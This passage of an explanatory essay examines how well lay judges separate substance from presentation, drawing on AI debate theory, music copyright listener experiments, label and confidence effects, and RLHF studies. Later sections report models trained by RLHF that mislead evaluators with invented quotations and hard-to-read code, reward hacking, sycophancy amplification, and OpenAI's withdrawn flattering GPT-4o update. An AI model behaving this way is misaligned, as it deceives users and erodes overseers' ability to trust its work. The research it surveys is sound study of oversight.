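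Deciding which questions the 1% refers to is difficult. Suppose people are wrong on 100 of 10,000 ordinary questions. Trained players might steer 40% of their debates toward those 100, and the judge would then be wrong in 40% of debates despite an error rate of 1% on ordinary questions. Developers can see which questions the trained players bring to the judge, but they still have to assume an error rate for those questions. Irving suggests enforcing the limit by saving a copy of Bob before the debate begins and testing how often the copy rejects randomly chosen questions. This assumes that developers know which population of questions to sample from.

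In a comment on the post, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known right answer. Irving replied that developers could sometimes estimate ε by giving the same questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, or they could raise ε until the limit starts to block useful work, then lower it slightly. The first method fails if the experts share the lay judge's bias. The second finds the most protection against error that developers can have without blocking useful work, which could be much less than they need, and Irving conceded that it wasn't a great option.

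Wei Dai also worried that the defense gives Bob too much power. The questions relevant to any one dispute are a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob might overrule every judgment that matters and still stay under the limit. Irving's reply did not address this directly. In the version with the saved copy, Bob sees the main question first, so the objection seems to apply. Basing the limit on the questions in that debate would avoid the objection, but would bring back the problem of estimating people's error rate on unusual questions.

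Other work also does not provide the human error rate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) offers guarantees for a person checking a single model's claims, but anyone applying them must state how often that person carries out a check incorrectly. In a sketch of how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, UK AISI proposes testing judges on mathematics, where the right answers are known. It warns that their accuracy there may not carry over to other subjects, and expects that showing the human input is good will be one of the hardest parts of the argument.

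Even rare mistakes by the judge could matter a great deal during training. Most theory assumes that the players already know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) instead studies players who have to learn this from the verdicts. It constructs problems in which the players would make d mistakes under a perfect judge, but at least on the order of d × k if the judge errs k times. With d at 10 and k at 100, that is around 1,000 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. For a comparable problem in which the learner sees the correct answers, apart from 100 corrupted ones, the standard bound is closer to 150. These problems were built to be difficult, and judge errors may do less harm in real debates. The paper also gives problems that two cooperating players could learn but two opposing players could not.

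### The verdict is still a comparison

In the original proposal, the judge chooses between two players, however the debate narrows the question. Barnes and Christiano made the comparison explicit by asking judges which answer was better, because whether a sentence is true can be ambiguous. Debate therefore changes what the judge sees, but the judge still compares two sides.

One side wins a debate even if both are wrong, as with pairs of chatbot answers. According to the theory, training should eventually lead both sides to the right answer, because either could have won by giving it. This requires that the model can find the right answer and that the judge will recognize that the case for it is better.

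The judge also has to base the decision on the right part of the debate. Irving and colleagues let a player win by refuting one of the opponent's points, because otherwise the players would have to argue about everything. But they worry that a judge who was moved by one point will still believe it after the opponent has shown that another was misleading. That judge would be comparing overall impressions, much as a juror compares the feel of two songs.

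Self-play may partly protect judges from being swayed by surface features. A trick that works equally well for both sides, such as a confident tone, should mostly cancel out once two copies of the same model have learned it. But self-play won't remove an advantage that only one answer has. If the judge already believes the false answer, or if that answer is easier to explain, the player defending it keeps that advantage even when the players are equally skilled.

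Picking a winner also rewards overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest player says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. The claim will turn out to be true 98% of the time, and each time the dishonest player's number will look better. Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to score the probabilities instead of choosing the closer one. Under a logarithmic score, the player receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened:

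honest: 0.98 × ln(0.98) + 0.02 × ln(0.02) = −0.098
dishonest: 0.98 × ln(0.9999) + 0.02 × ln(0.0001) = −0.184

The honest player now does better on average, because the dishonest player is penalized so heavily for the rare failures. But the score depends on an accurate judgment of what happened. If the judge wrongly accepts the claim every time, the dishonest player does better again.

Irving and colleagues expected that people wouldn't have time to judge every debate, so they proposed training a model on past verdicts to judge most debates. They thought this model could be weaker than the debaters, assuming that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. It would have the same role and the same weaknesses as the reward model in RLHF.

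## Do lay judges respond to substance or to presentation?

A verdict on a debate, a pair of songs or a pair of answers is useful only to the extent that it depends on their content. Experimenters can check whether it does by changing the presentation but not the content. If people's verdicts then change, some of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. Reversing the lengths of the legal memos came close to such a test, but the longer versions may also have contained better analysis. Music allows a cleaner test because musicians can play the same notes in very different ways.

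### One composition, two performances

In the US, a song on the radio usually has two copyrights, as a review in Jotwell explains. One covers the composition (melody, harmony, rhythm and lyrics). The other covers the recording, including the performer's choices of tempo, key, instruments and style. Different people often own the two. A songwriter who sues over a composition can't win by showing that the recordings share a tempo or drum sound, because the composition copyright doesn't cover those. But most jurors can't read sheet music, so they hear the composition only through a performance.

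*An Empirical Examination of the Lay Listener Test in Music Composition Copyright Infringement* (Lund, 2011) tested whether lay listeners can separate substance from presentation. Participants compared songs from two real lawsuits. They were randomly assigned to hear a pair performed either alike, with the same tempo, key, instruments and style, or differently. The compositions themselves did not change between versions. Participants rated the similarity of the compositions from 1 to 5 and decided whether they were substantially similar under a standard jury instruction.

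One pair came from *Swirsky v. Carey*, a dispute over Mariah Carey's "Thank God I Found You". When the two songs were performed similarly, 86% of listeners found them substantially similar, but when they were performed differently, 85% found them not substantially similar. Performance also affected whether listeners thought one songwriter had copied from the other at all.

These figures imply a high error rate whether or not the songs really are substantially similar. If they are, listeners were right 86% of the time in one condition and 15% in the other, for an average of 50.5%. If they are not, the average is 49.5%. Either way, listeners did no better than chance overall. A bigger jury would not help, because its majority would almost always follow the performance.

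The second pair, "Feelings" and "Pour Toi", came from *Gaste v. Kaiserman*, in which a jury had found infringement. Performance affected these verdicts too, but less. *Music Copyright Project*, a web page about the experiment, suggests that performance mattered less because the two compositions are nearly identical. The Jotwell review says the order in which participants heard the pairs could also explain the difference. With only two pairs, it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

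The experiment used performances made for it, so it shows that performance can reverse a verdict but not how often this happens at trial. Lund considered remedies such as expert evidence and playing jurors more than one recording of each piece, but doubted they would help much, because jurors also poorly understand what counts as original in copyright law.

### Listeners compared with courts

Lay listeners did better in a test with commercial recordings. Yuan, Cronin and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases*, compared listeners' judgments with the outcomes of disputes from seven jurisdictions. The outcome was infringement in 18 cases and no infringement in 22. Twenty-eight people heard the disputed passages, which averaged 25 seconds, from the full recordings. Another 23 heard only the melodies, played on a computer piano in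 the same key and at the same tempo, and separately read the lyrics. Everyone rated how similar each pair was and said whether the later work infringed.

The researchers expected participants to match court outcomes most often when they heard only the melody, which courts have traditionally given the most weight. Individual participants matched 57.9% of outcomes with full audio, 57.5% with melody only and 51.5% with lyrics only. Answering "no infringement" every time would have matched 55%.

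*Perceptual Vs. Automated Judgements of Music Copyright Infringement* (Yuan, Oishi and colleagues, 2020), a smaller study, found similar results. Its 20 participants matched between 50% and 60% of the outcomes in 17 cases, whichever version they heard or read. Two algorithms each matched 12 of the 17, or 71%. The participants were also right almost every time about randomly paired songs that nobody had sued over, so they struggled only with the disputed ones.

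In the larger study, agreement with the courts was much higher, at 83%, when Yuan and colleagues averaged the full-audio group's answers for each case and chose the cutoff that best separated the two outcomes. Part of the improvement comes from averaging, and part from no longer relying on participants' own sense of how much similarity is too much.

An invented example shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose 30% of listeners say "infringement" in every case where the court found it, and 20% say so in every other case. Individual listeners then match the court 57.5% of the time:

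(0.30 × 18 + 0.80 × 22) / 40 = 0.575

A majority vote of the listeners never finds infringement, so it matches only 55% of the outcomes. But a rule that finds infringement whenever more than 25% of listeners do gets all 40 cases right. The listeners know which pairs are more alike, but they require too much similarity before finding infringement. Yuan and colleagues' participants did lean toward "no infringement", and their similarity ratings predicted outcomes better than their verdicts did. A jury has to apply its own threshold and can't correct it this way, because it sees only one case.

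Yuan and colleagues also tested two algorithms. One lines up the two melodies and counts identical notes, and with the best cutoff it matched 75% of outcomes. The other compares the sound of the recordings, mainly their timbre and rhythm, and matched 68%. The listeners matched only three more cases out of 40 than the melody algorithm did. All these figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each cutoff to fit the cases they then scored. With cutoffs from earlier studies, the melody algorithm matched only 68% to 70%, and the listeners' figure would presumably fall on new cases too.

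Participants' answers predicted outcomes better than chance when they were given full audio or only the melody, but not when they were given only the lyrics. The lyrics result may not hold in general, because nearly all the participants were native Chinese speakers, most of the songs were in English, and lyrics mattered much more in some disputes than in others.

### Why performance misled one group and not the other

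Lund found that performance distorts judgments of a composition, while Yuan and colleagues found that hearing the whole performance did no harm. But the second study's data support Lund. Participants' ratings of the bare melodies correlated at 0.77 with the share of identical notes, but for the full recordings the correlation was only 0.41. Squaring these correlations shows that the share of identical notes accounts for 59% of the variation in ratings of the melodies, but only 17% for the full recordings. So listeners to the full recordings were responding largely to something other than matching notes.

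Some of what they responded to was probably relevant. A recording also conveys harmony and rhythm, which are part of the composition, and lyrics, which bare melodies leave out. Many of the 40 disputes concerned more than a tune. Someone who borrows a melody may also borrow the arrangement, so a shared sound is a clue to copying even though the law does not protect the sound itself. Lund removed that clue by assigning performances at random, but it remains in commercial recordings.

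Judges and jurors may have heard the same recordings and reacted to the same irrelevant features, so the agreement between listeners and courts may partly reflect a shared mistake. Yuan and colleagues' data can't rule out this less favorable explanation.

Two of the study's cases show sound misleading people in opposite directions. George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" and the earlier "He's So Fine" share more than half of their notes in the disputed passages, and a judge held Harrison liable for copying unconsciously. Listeners to the full recordings rated their similarity below 2 out of 5. In *Vargas v. Pfizer*, a drum track and the music in a painkiller advertisement had nearly identical rhythms played on nearly identical drum sounds. The judge dismissed the claim because the pattern was so common that the advertiser's composer could have arrived at it independently.

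### Court decisions as an answer key

Court outcomes are a poor answer key, partly because people rarely pay for a trial when the result is obvious. Most clear cases of copying, and most hopeless claims, end before a court decides them. Reasonable people disagree about most of the cases that remain. Yuan and colleagues' sample includes a rare exception, a Japanese dispute in which the two melodies were identical and the publisher apologized and dropped the songwriter. A low match rate on these cases is therefore weak evidence of how well people would do on a typical pair of songs.

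A defendant can also win for reasons unrelated to how the songs sound. In *Selle v. Gibb*, a case over the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love", the two melodies were strikingly similar and the jury found for the plaintiff. The judge overturned the verdict because there was no good evidence that the Bee Gees had ever had access to the plaintiff's song. A listener in the experiment who agreed with the jury therefore counts as wrong.

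At least one entry in the answer key is doubtful. Yuan and colleagues list *Swirsky v. Carey* as a finding of infringement, but the Ninth Circuit decided only that the case should go to trial. Yuan and colleagues also question the verdict against "Blurred Lines", whose "signature phrase" shares 45% of its notes with the one in Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". Two random melodies built from the same scale could easily share as large a proportion.

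The courts also did not all apply the same standard. US courts alone use several tests, and a quarter of the 40 cases came from other countries. Yuan and colleagues suggest that future experiments use cover versions, or songs altered by a known amount, so that the right answer does not depend on a court's ruling.

Disagreement with the courts varied much more from case to case than from person to person, so participants tended to disagree with the courts about the same songs. This could mean that the courts were right and participants made a systematic error, or that the courts were wrong about those songs and participants listened competently.

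### Knowing how a work came about

Jurors usually learn a lot about a dispute before they compare the works. *Arnstein*'s two steps require them to set aside their conclusion about copying while they judge whether the works are too similar. *Judging Similarity* (Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) tested whether people can do this.

In the first experiment, 152 people recruited online rated eight pairs of images for similarity on a scale from 1 to 7. The instructions were to consider only the images. One group also read that the creator of the later image had copied the earlier one, and the other group read that the creator had not known about the earlier image. The average rating was 4.61 in the copying group and 4.28 in the other (p = .009).

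A third of a point is a modest difference. The study's test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person from the copying group would give higher ratings than one from the other group about 62% of the time (50% would mean no effect). The effect reached 0.69 points for one pair of rugs but was absent for a pair based on the painting *American Gothic*. Only two of the eight pairs showed a significant difference on their own, and without those two the overall result was no longer significant by the usual standard (p = .068).

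The second experiment used one pair of photographs and a scale from 1 to 10. All participants knew that one photograph was a copy and that a finding of substantial similarity could make the copier liable. Of the 352 people in the main comparison, some read that the original photographer had spent about two months designing and setting up the shot, and the rest read that this had taken about ten minutes.

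| Time spent on the original | Average similarity | Rated 5 or lower | Rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 6.7 | 26% | 20% |
| Two months | 7.2 | 17% | 29% |

This difference was also significant (p = .030), though a person who had read about the longer effort gave a higher rating than one who had read about the shorter effort only about 57% of the time. Another 141 people read either that the copy had cut sales of the original by more than 60% or that it had not affected them. The two groups gave the same ratings.

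That last result is odd, because under the economic argument for lay judgment, lost sales are the harm that matters and effort is irrelevant. But the lost-sales comparison was too small to rule out an effect as large as the one for effort. Balganesh and colleagues stopped recruiting for it once early results showed no difference, and assigned the remaining participants to the effort comparison. Checking results before deciding whom else to recruit makes chance findings more likely, so the evidence on effort is somewhat weaker than its p-value suggests.

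Different mechanisms could explain the two effects. Someone who knows that one image copies another may look harder for similarities and find real ones that other viewers miss, much as Lee and Moshirnia expect jurors to find more when a lawyer points them out. Extra attention explains the effect of effort less well, since everyone in that experiment already knew about the copying. Balganesh and colleagues suspect that people found it more unfair to copy two months of work and, knowing that similarity led to liability, saw more similarity. A more charitable reading is that a photographer who spends two months arranging a shot has probably made more original choices, which copyright does protect. However, participants only had to say how alike the two images were.

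Even a small shift can matter when a verdict depends on a threshold. Suppose six jurors vote independently, and each finds infringement if they would rate the similarity above 5. The chance of a unanimous finding is then 0.74⁶, or about 17%, for the ten-minute photograph, and 0.83⁶, or about 32%, for the two-month one. This is only an illustration, because real jurors discuss the case and nobody asked these participants whether the similarity was "substantial".

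Avery and Schuster found a related effect of the creator's identity in a newer experiment, *AI Artists on the Stand*. They had 397 people read about a company that commissioned advertising images in the style of an emerging painter. Some read that the company had hired a freelance designer, and others that it had used an AI image generator. Both groups saw the same images, and the instructions explained that copyright does not protect style. People who thought an AI had made the new image were more likely to find substantial similarity and to favor a finding of infringement. They also found the image less beautiful.

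AI developers can avoid most of these influences by not telling annotators where an answer came from. This is harder for courts, because plaintiffs prove copying with evidence about how the defendant worked. But a court could ask jurors to compare the works before they hear that evidence.

### A label that makes readers less careful

Information about the source can also affect how well people judge an argument. Logical fallacies are useful for studying this because a careful reader can find the mistake without knowing anything about the subject. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 US adults read 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that people in Nepal should go on fearing snakes because they always have. Participants rated the logic of each comment from 1 to 5, and at the end rated their trust in the commenter.

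Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels. The comments did not change with the label, and people had actually written all of them with help from AI.

| Label | Average logic rating, fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
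| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Readers rated sound comments about 3.84 whatever the label. Those who saw no label rated sound comments about 1.4 points above fallacious ones, but those who saw the "human" label rated them only about 0.5 points above, so the label reduced the difference by roughly two thirds.

Readers with no label were just as critical as those who thought an AI had written the comments, so people were not simply marking down AI. The "human" labels seem to have made people less careful. Participants who saw either label that put the human first finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28 and were just as confident in their ratings.

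The ratings from readers who saw no labels are good evidence that lay people can respond to substance. These readers had read only a brief introduction to fallacies, and even expert annotators often disagree about the comments in this collection. Nahar and colleagues also gave the comments to three AI models that are no longer current. Labels barely affected the models' ratings, but those ratings differed by only 0.7 to 1.2 points between sound and fallacious comments. People and models may use the scale differently, so this small gap doesn't prove that the people were better judges.

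Participants rated one comment at a time. In a side-by-side comparison, a label on both items would favor neither, but if it made the judge read both less carefully, the better item would win less often.

### Confident wording

A confident tone is part of the answer, so a developer can't simply remove it like a label. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had language models answer the same prompts in more and less assertive styles, and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. Changing a model's style can also change its accuracy, so the researchers checked the answers themselves. Crowd workers missed more factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger when the answer was assertive. The models are now obsolete, but the finding presumably still applies because it concerns human readers.

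The crowd workers in that experiment looked for errors in individual answers. Seeing a hesitant correct answer beside a confident wrong one might help readers notice the error, but that probably depends on whether they can check the point on which the two differ.

If confidence hides errors, it matters how much confidence models add. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five language models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. In one example, a radiologist had named a lung disease as one possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and the model's paraphrase stated that it was the cause.

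The researchers measured changes in certainty by giving another model the original and the rewrite, unlabeled, and having it pick the one that expressed more certainty. Depending on the rewriting model and the task, between 12.5% and 75% of rewrites changed the certainty. Most of the rewriting models raised it about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, though Llama 3.3 lowered it more often in the radiology reports.

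Models changed the certainty of scientific findings most often when rewriting them in the style of *The New York Times*. When Belem and colleagues applied the same measure to human-written news about these findings, only 24% of the texts had changed the certainty. Telling the models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original level of certainty reduced their average rate on the news task from 64% to 42%. The remaining errors raised and lowered the certainty about equally often.

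Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences in the radiology reports after one paraphrase, and of 40% after five successive paraphrases.

Belem and colleagues found that people have trouble noticing changes in certainty when a text is rewritten. When 129 people compared originals and rewrites side by side, they agreed only weakly about which was more certain (0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Someone who sees only the rewrite has even less chance of noticing that a "may" has disappeared. The study did not test whether readers of the rewrites came to believe false things.

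### Crowd workers and professional translators

Translation adds a difficulty because readers have to compare a translation with its source to know whether it is right. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators reassess the leading English-to-German and Chinese-to-English entries in a 2020 machine translation competition. The translators saw each passage in its full document, and marked and classified individual errors. They clearly preferred the human translations to the machine ones. Their ranking differed substantially from the official one, which was based on crowd workers' scores and did not show as clear a preference.

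The professionals marked errors while the crowd workers gave overall scores, so the two groups differed in method as well as expertise. But professionals still put the human translations first when they gave overall scores, so expertise seems to account for at least part of the difference. Freitag and colleagues suspected that crowd workers preferred literal translations because these are easier to check against the source word by word. That preference would penalize a translator who departs from the wording to convey the meaning.

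The machine systems in that competition are long out of date, and professionals might rate current ones much higher. The result is still a warning about using crowd scores to decide when machines have matched human quality. If crowd judges can't see a system's remaining faults, its work can appear to them as good as a human's while professionals still find it clearly worse.

### When appearance is a useful clue

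One objection applies to most of these experiments. Lund assigned performances at random, and Nahar and colleagues did the same with labels, so neither cue was evidence of quality. Outside the laboratory, such cues may be useful, as length was to Jones and Alcock's novices. For example, readers can sometimes tell from a byline that the writer knows the subject.

How much a clue is worth depends on how much more often it appears when the conclusion is true:

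odds after seeing the clue = odds before × P(clue if true) / P(clue if false)

Suppose songs share an arrangement in 60% of cases of copying and 30% of cases of independent creation (invented figures). A shared arrangement then doubles the odds of copying, so listeners should consider it. In Lund's experiment the two probabilities were equal, so a shared arrangement should not have changed the odds. Even where a shared arrangement is evidence of copying, it is not evidence that the copier took too much of the composition. Participants let the arrangement influence their answers to both questions.

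The experiments also suggest that people rely on presentation most when the right judgment is open to debate. Performance mattered less for the two nearly identical songs than for the pair whose similarity was debatable, and labels affected the ratings of flawed arguments but not of sound ones. The lawsuits that reach trial are mostly close calls, so jurors may often face such judgments. Annotators probably do too when they compare two answers by the same model that differ little in quality.

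A clue also loses value when somebody changes a text's appearance without changing its substance. Suppose a writer states 100 claims flatly, of which 90 are true, and hedges another 100, of which 60 are true. The hedges usefully tell readers where to be careful. Now a model rewrites the text and removes the hedges from 40 of the doubtful claims, of which 24 are true. Of the 140 claims now stated flatly, 114, or 81%, are true. A reader who has learned to expect 90% of flat claims to be true will trust these too much, and can't tell which ones used to be hedged.

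The model in this example removes hedges regardless of which claims are true, and has no stake in the reader's verdict. But a lawyer who chooses how a witness plays a melody for the jury wants to win the case, and will prefer the performance that makes the two songs sound most alike or least alike, depending on which side the lawyer represents.

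## Does training on human choices make the errors worse?

RLHF trains a model to give answers that people are predicted to prefer, so in theory it could raise approval without improving quality. The best-known experiment on whether this happens with real people is in dispute.

### Verdicts before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared people's verdicts on a model's work before and after RLHF. They used two tasks with known answers, so they could count the mistakes.

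One task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model picked one of two answers and argued for it. The judges were 35 people hired through a freelancing site, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They saw the passage, both answers and the model's argument, and had 3 minutes to decide which answer was right. The other task came from APPS, a collection of programming problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had 10 minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests.

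Each evaluator rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. They didn't know whether the output came from the trained or the untrained model. The programming students knew the language, so they were not lay judges in the usual sense. Their main limitation was lack of time, as it is for many annotators.

Wen and colleagues trained models on three different rewards. For one reading model, the reward model learned from people's ratings of individual arguments, and for the other, from about 39,000 side-by-side choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. They had too few human verdicts on code to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. In a pilot, people checking code had written an average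 of 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing the two easiest tests correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for true correctness.

| | Reading, reward from ratings | Reading, reward from Arena choices | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
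| Wrong outputs approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models barely improved at the tasks. The last row gives the false positive rate on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. It rose by 24.1 points in the first reading experiment and 18.3 points in programming.

The evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full 3 minutes on the reading task for both versions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Most evaluators made more mistakes with the trained model, including nine of the ten programmers, though with so few programmers that result was barely significant (p = .049).

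The evaluators' written reasons suggest how training changed the models' wrong answers. The untrained reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. The trained model stuck to its answer and invented more plausible evidence, such as statistics in a made-up quotation. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to read, so they relied on their own tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58%, but it was clearly laid out, and an evaluator could find the error.

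Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, using the full set of tests for programs and the known answers for questions. The models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### One output at a time

The readers saw two possible answers but an argument for only one of them, and the programmers saw a single program, so neither group chose between two outputs. The results therefore show that training can make wrong work pass inspection more often, but they do not directly show that wrong work would win more comparisons with correct work.

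An invented example shows why judging answers one at a time can give different results from comparing them side by side. Suppose wrong answers score 0 for persuasiveness and right ones score 1, and people approve an answer with a probability that follows the Bradley-Terry curve against a fixed standard of 0.5. They would approve 38% of wrong answers and 62% of right ones. They would choose the right answer 73% of the time when comparing the two side by side.

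| Effect of training | Wrong answers approved | Right answer chosen side by side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 73% |
| Makes all answers more persuasive by 1 | 62% | 73% |
| Makes only wrong answers more persuasive by 1 | 62% | 50% |

The false positive rate rises by 24 points in both of the last two rows, much as it did in the reading experiment. But the comparison is as good as ever in one row and has become worthless in the other, so a rise in false positives can't be used to determine whether the comparison still works.

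After the model was trained on individual ratings, readers misjudged its answers 58.5% of the time overall, worse than chance. If about half of its answers were right, as expected from guessing between two options, readers must have approved wrong answers more often than right ones. They might well have preferred the wrong answers in a side-by-side comparison too. This evidence is weaker for the Arena reward, where the error rate stayed just under 50%.

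### Faults in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, tried to build on this experiment but found problems with it. They first shared their findings in 2025, and ICLR published them in its 2026 blog post track. When they reran the original code, their trained reading model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues supplied already answered B 88.5% of the time.

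The likely explanation was that the model's input left out the information it needed. The code cut the input to 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it rated 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the question. A model that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed the rest would have been right only about 56% of the time.

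During reinforcement learning, the reward model had even less information, because it received the question, the options and the argument but none of the story. It could favor an accurate quotation over an invented one only by how each sounded. The reward model fitted to individual ratings had also been trained without the stories. So the language model had little chance of being right, and it was rewarded for a convincing argument whether or not it was right.

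In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the reading experiment that used the Arena reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, so they had to replace Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts. They also had the model reason before it answered instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to identify which quotations appeared in the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had slipped from about 52% to about 50%.

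Chandna and colleagues made several changes at once, so they also tested the new model and instructions without the stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the story produced most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which doesn't fit their summary's claim that the missing information caused all of the reward hacking. Some of the reward hacking apparently depended on the older model or on the order in which it wrote its reasoning and its answer.

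The re-examination covers one of the three experiments. Chandna and colleagues had a limited computing budget and did not retrain the model that learned from individual ratings, though they expected it to have the same faults. They did not retrain the programming model either, and would have been somewhat surprised if the cut-off text explained most of its effect.

They also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining errors are more convincing than before. Even if they are, people might accept fewer errors overall. In the original study, the untrained model was wrong about 48% of the time and people approved 46.7% of those answers, so about 22% of all its answers were wrong and approved. If the corrected model is wrong 28% of the time and people approve 70% of those answers, that share would be about 20%. Training would then have left users slightly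 better off, even though it made each error harder to catch.

### What the dispute leaves standing

Chandna and colleagues consider it clearly true in theory that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. But they object that the experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF with paid annotators, and they think its size is probably much inflated.

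The original team defended the design, saying they had left out the story on purpose to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document, as in earlier research on debate. They added that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories still have to accept this. They had not instructed the model to deceive, shown it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded any. They therefore considered the deception unintended, even though the flaws in the reward were deliberate.

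This reply would be reasonable if Wen and colleagues had presented their experiment as a study of what happens when supervisors can't check the work. A reward that can't detect false claims is a good way to study that. But they presented the experiment as a standard pipeline with innocuous rewards, and did not mention that the reward model was not given the story. Their human evaluators could read the story, though only for 3 minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

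The reading results are best treated as evidence of what training does when neither the model nor its judge has the facts. The programming result is stronger because most of the problem descriptions were complete, the model could have earned its reward by writing correct programs, and real programmers were fooled more often after training. But the reward came from two easy tests rather than human choices, so the result is evidence about superficial checking more than about side-by-side judgment.

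### Agreeing with the user

Researchers have looked more closely at sycophancy, the error of telling people they are right when they aren't. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, examined comparisons that the company had collected from annotators. Annotators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. This held after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

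Sharma and colleagues also found that people, and reward models trained on people's choices, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake over a correct one. But Wen and colleagues point out that a model explicitly instructed to deceive wrote the answers that people saw. The human result therefore shows that people can fall for such answers, but not that RLHF produces them.

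Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a lean among annotators becomes a habit in a model. Their analysis assumes that training finds the best trade-off between a higher reward and staying close to the starting model. In the simplest case, all the answers that agree with the user's mistake have one score and all the corrections have another. The trade-off then gives

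odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(β × gap)

Here the gap is the score of agreeing minus the score of correcting, and β is how hard training pushes for reward. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 53% of the time, which makes the gap 0.12, and the starting model agrees with 20% of users' mistakes. With other values of β and the opposite lean, the formula gives:

| β | Annotators favor agreeing, 53–47 | Annotators favor correcting, 53–47 |
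|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 22% | 18% |
| 10 | 45% | 7% |
| 20 | 73% | 2% |

Training on human choices amplifies people's preferences, so it makes an error worse only if people favor answers that contain it. A preference too slight to notice in a hundred comparisons can come to dominate the model's behavior. When annotators slightly prefer to see a mistake corrected, the same training nearly eliminates sycophancy.

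When scores vary among agreeing answers and among corrections, the effect of strong training depends mostly on the highest scores in each group. A few agreeing answers with very high scores can then increase sycophancy, even if corrections score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake or answers that correct it. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and the correcting answers scored higher for the rest.

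They then applied best-of-n selection to ordinary answers. As n increased, the winning answer became more sycophantic on questions where the reward favored agreeing and less sycophantic where it favored correcting. The experiment supports the predicted direction of change, but the scores came from reward models, and it did not check the annotators whose judgments trained those models.

Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the simple case above, the right amount equals the gap. The method needs software that can recognize endorsement, including endorsement through selective framing, and a model could learn to exploit that software's mistakes too.

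They also conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. Someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it, while an independent annotator may not. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but most feedback from the public comes from users rating replies to their own questions.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

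OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

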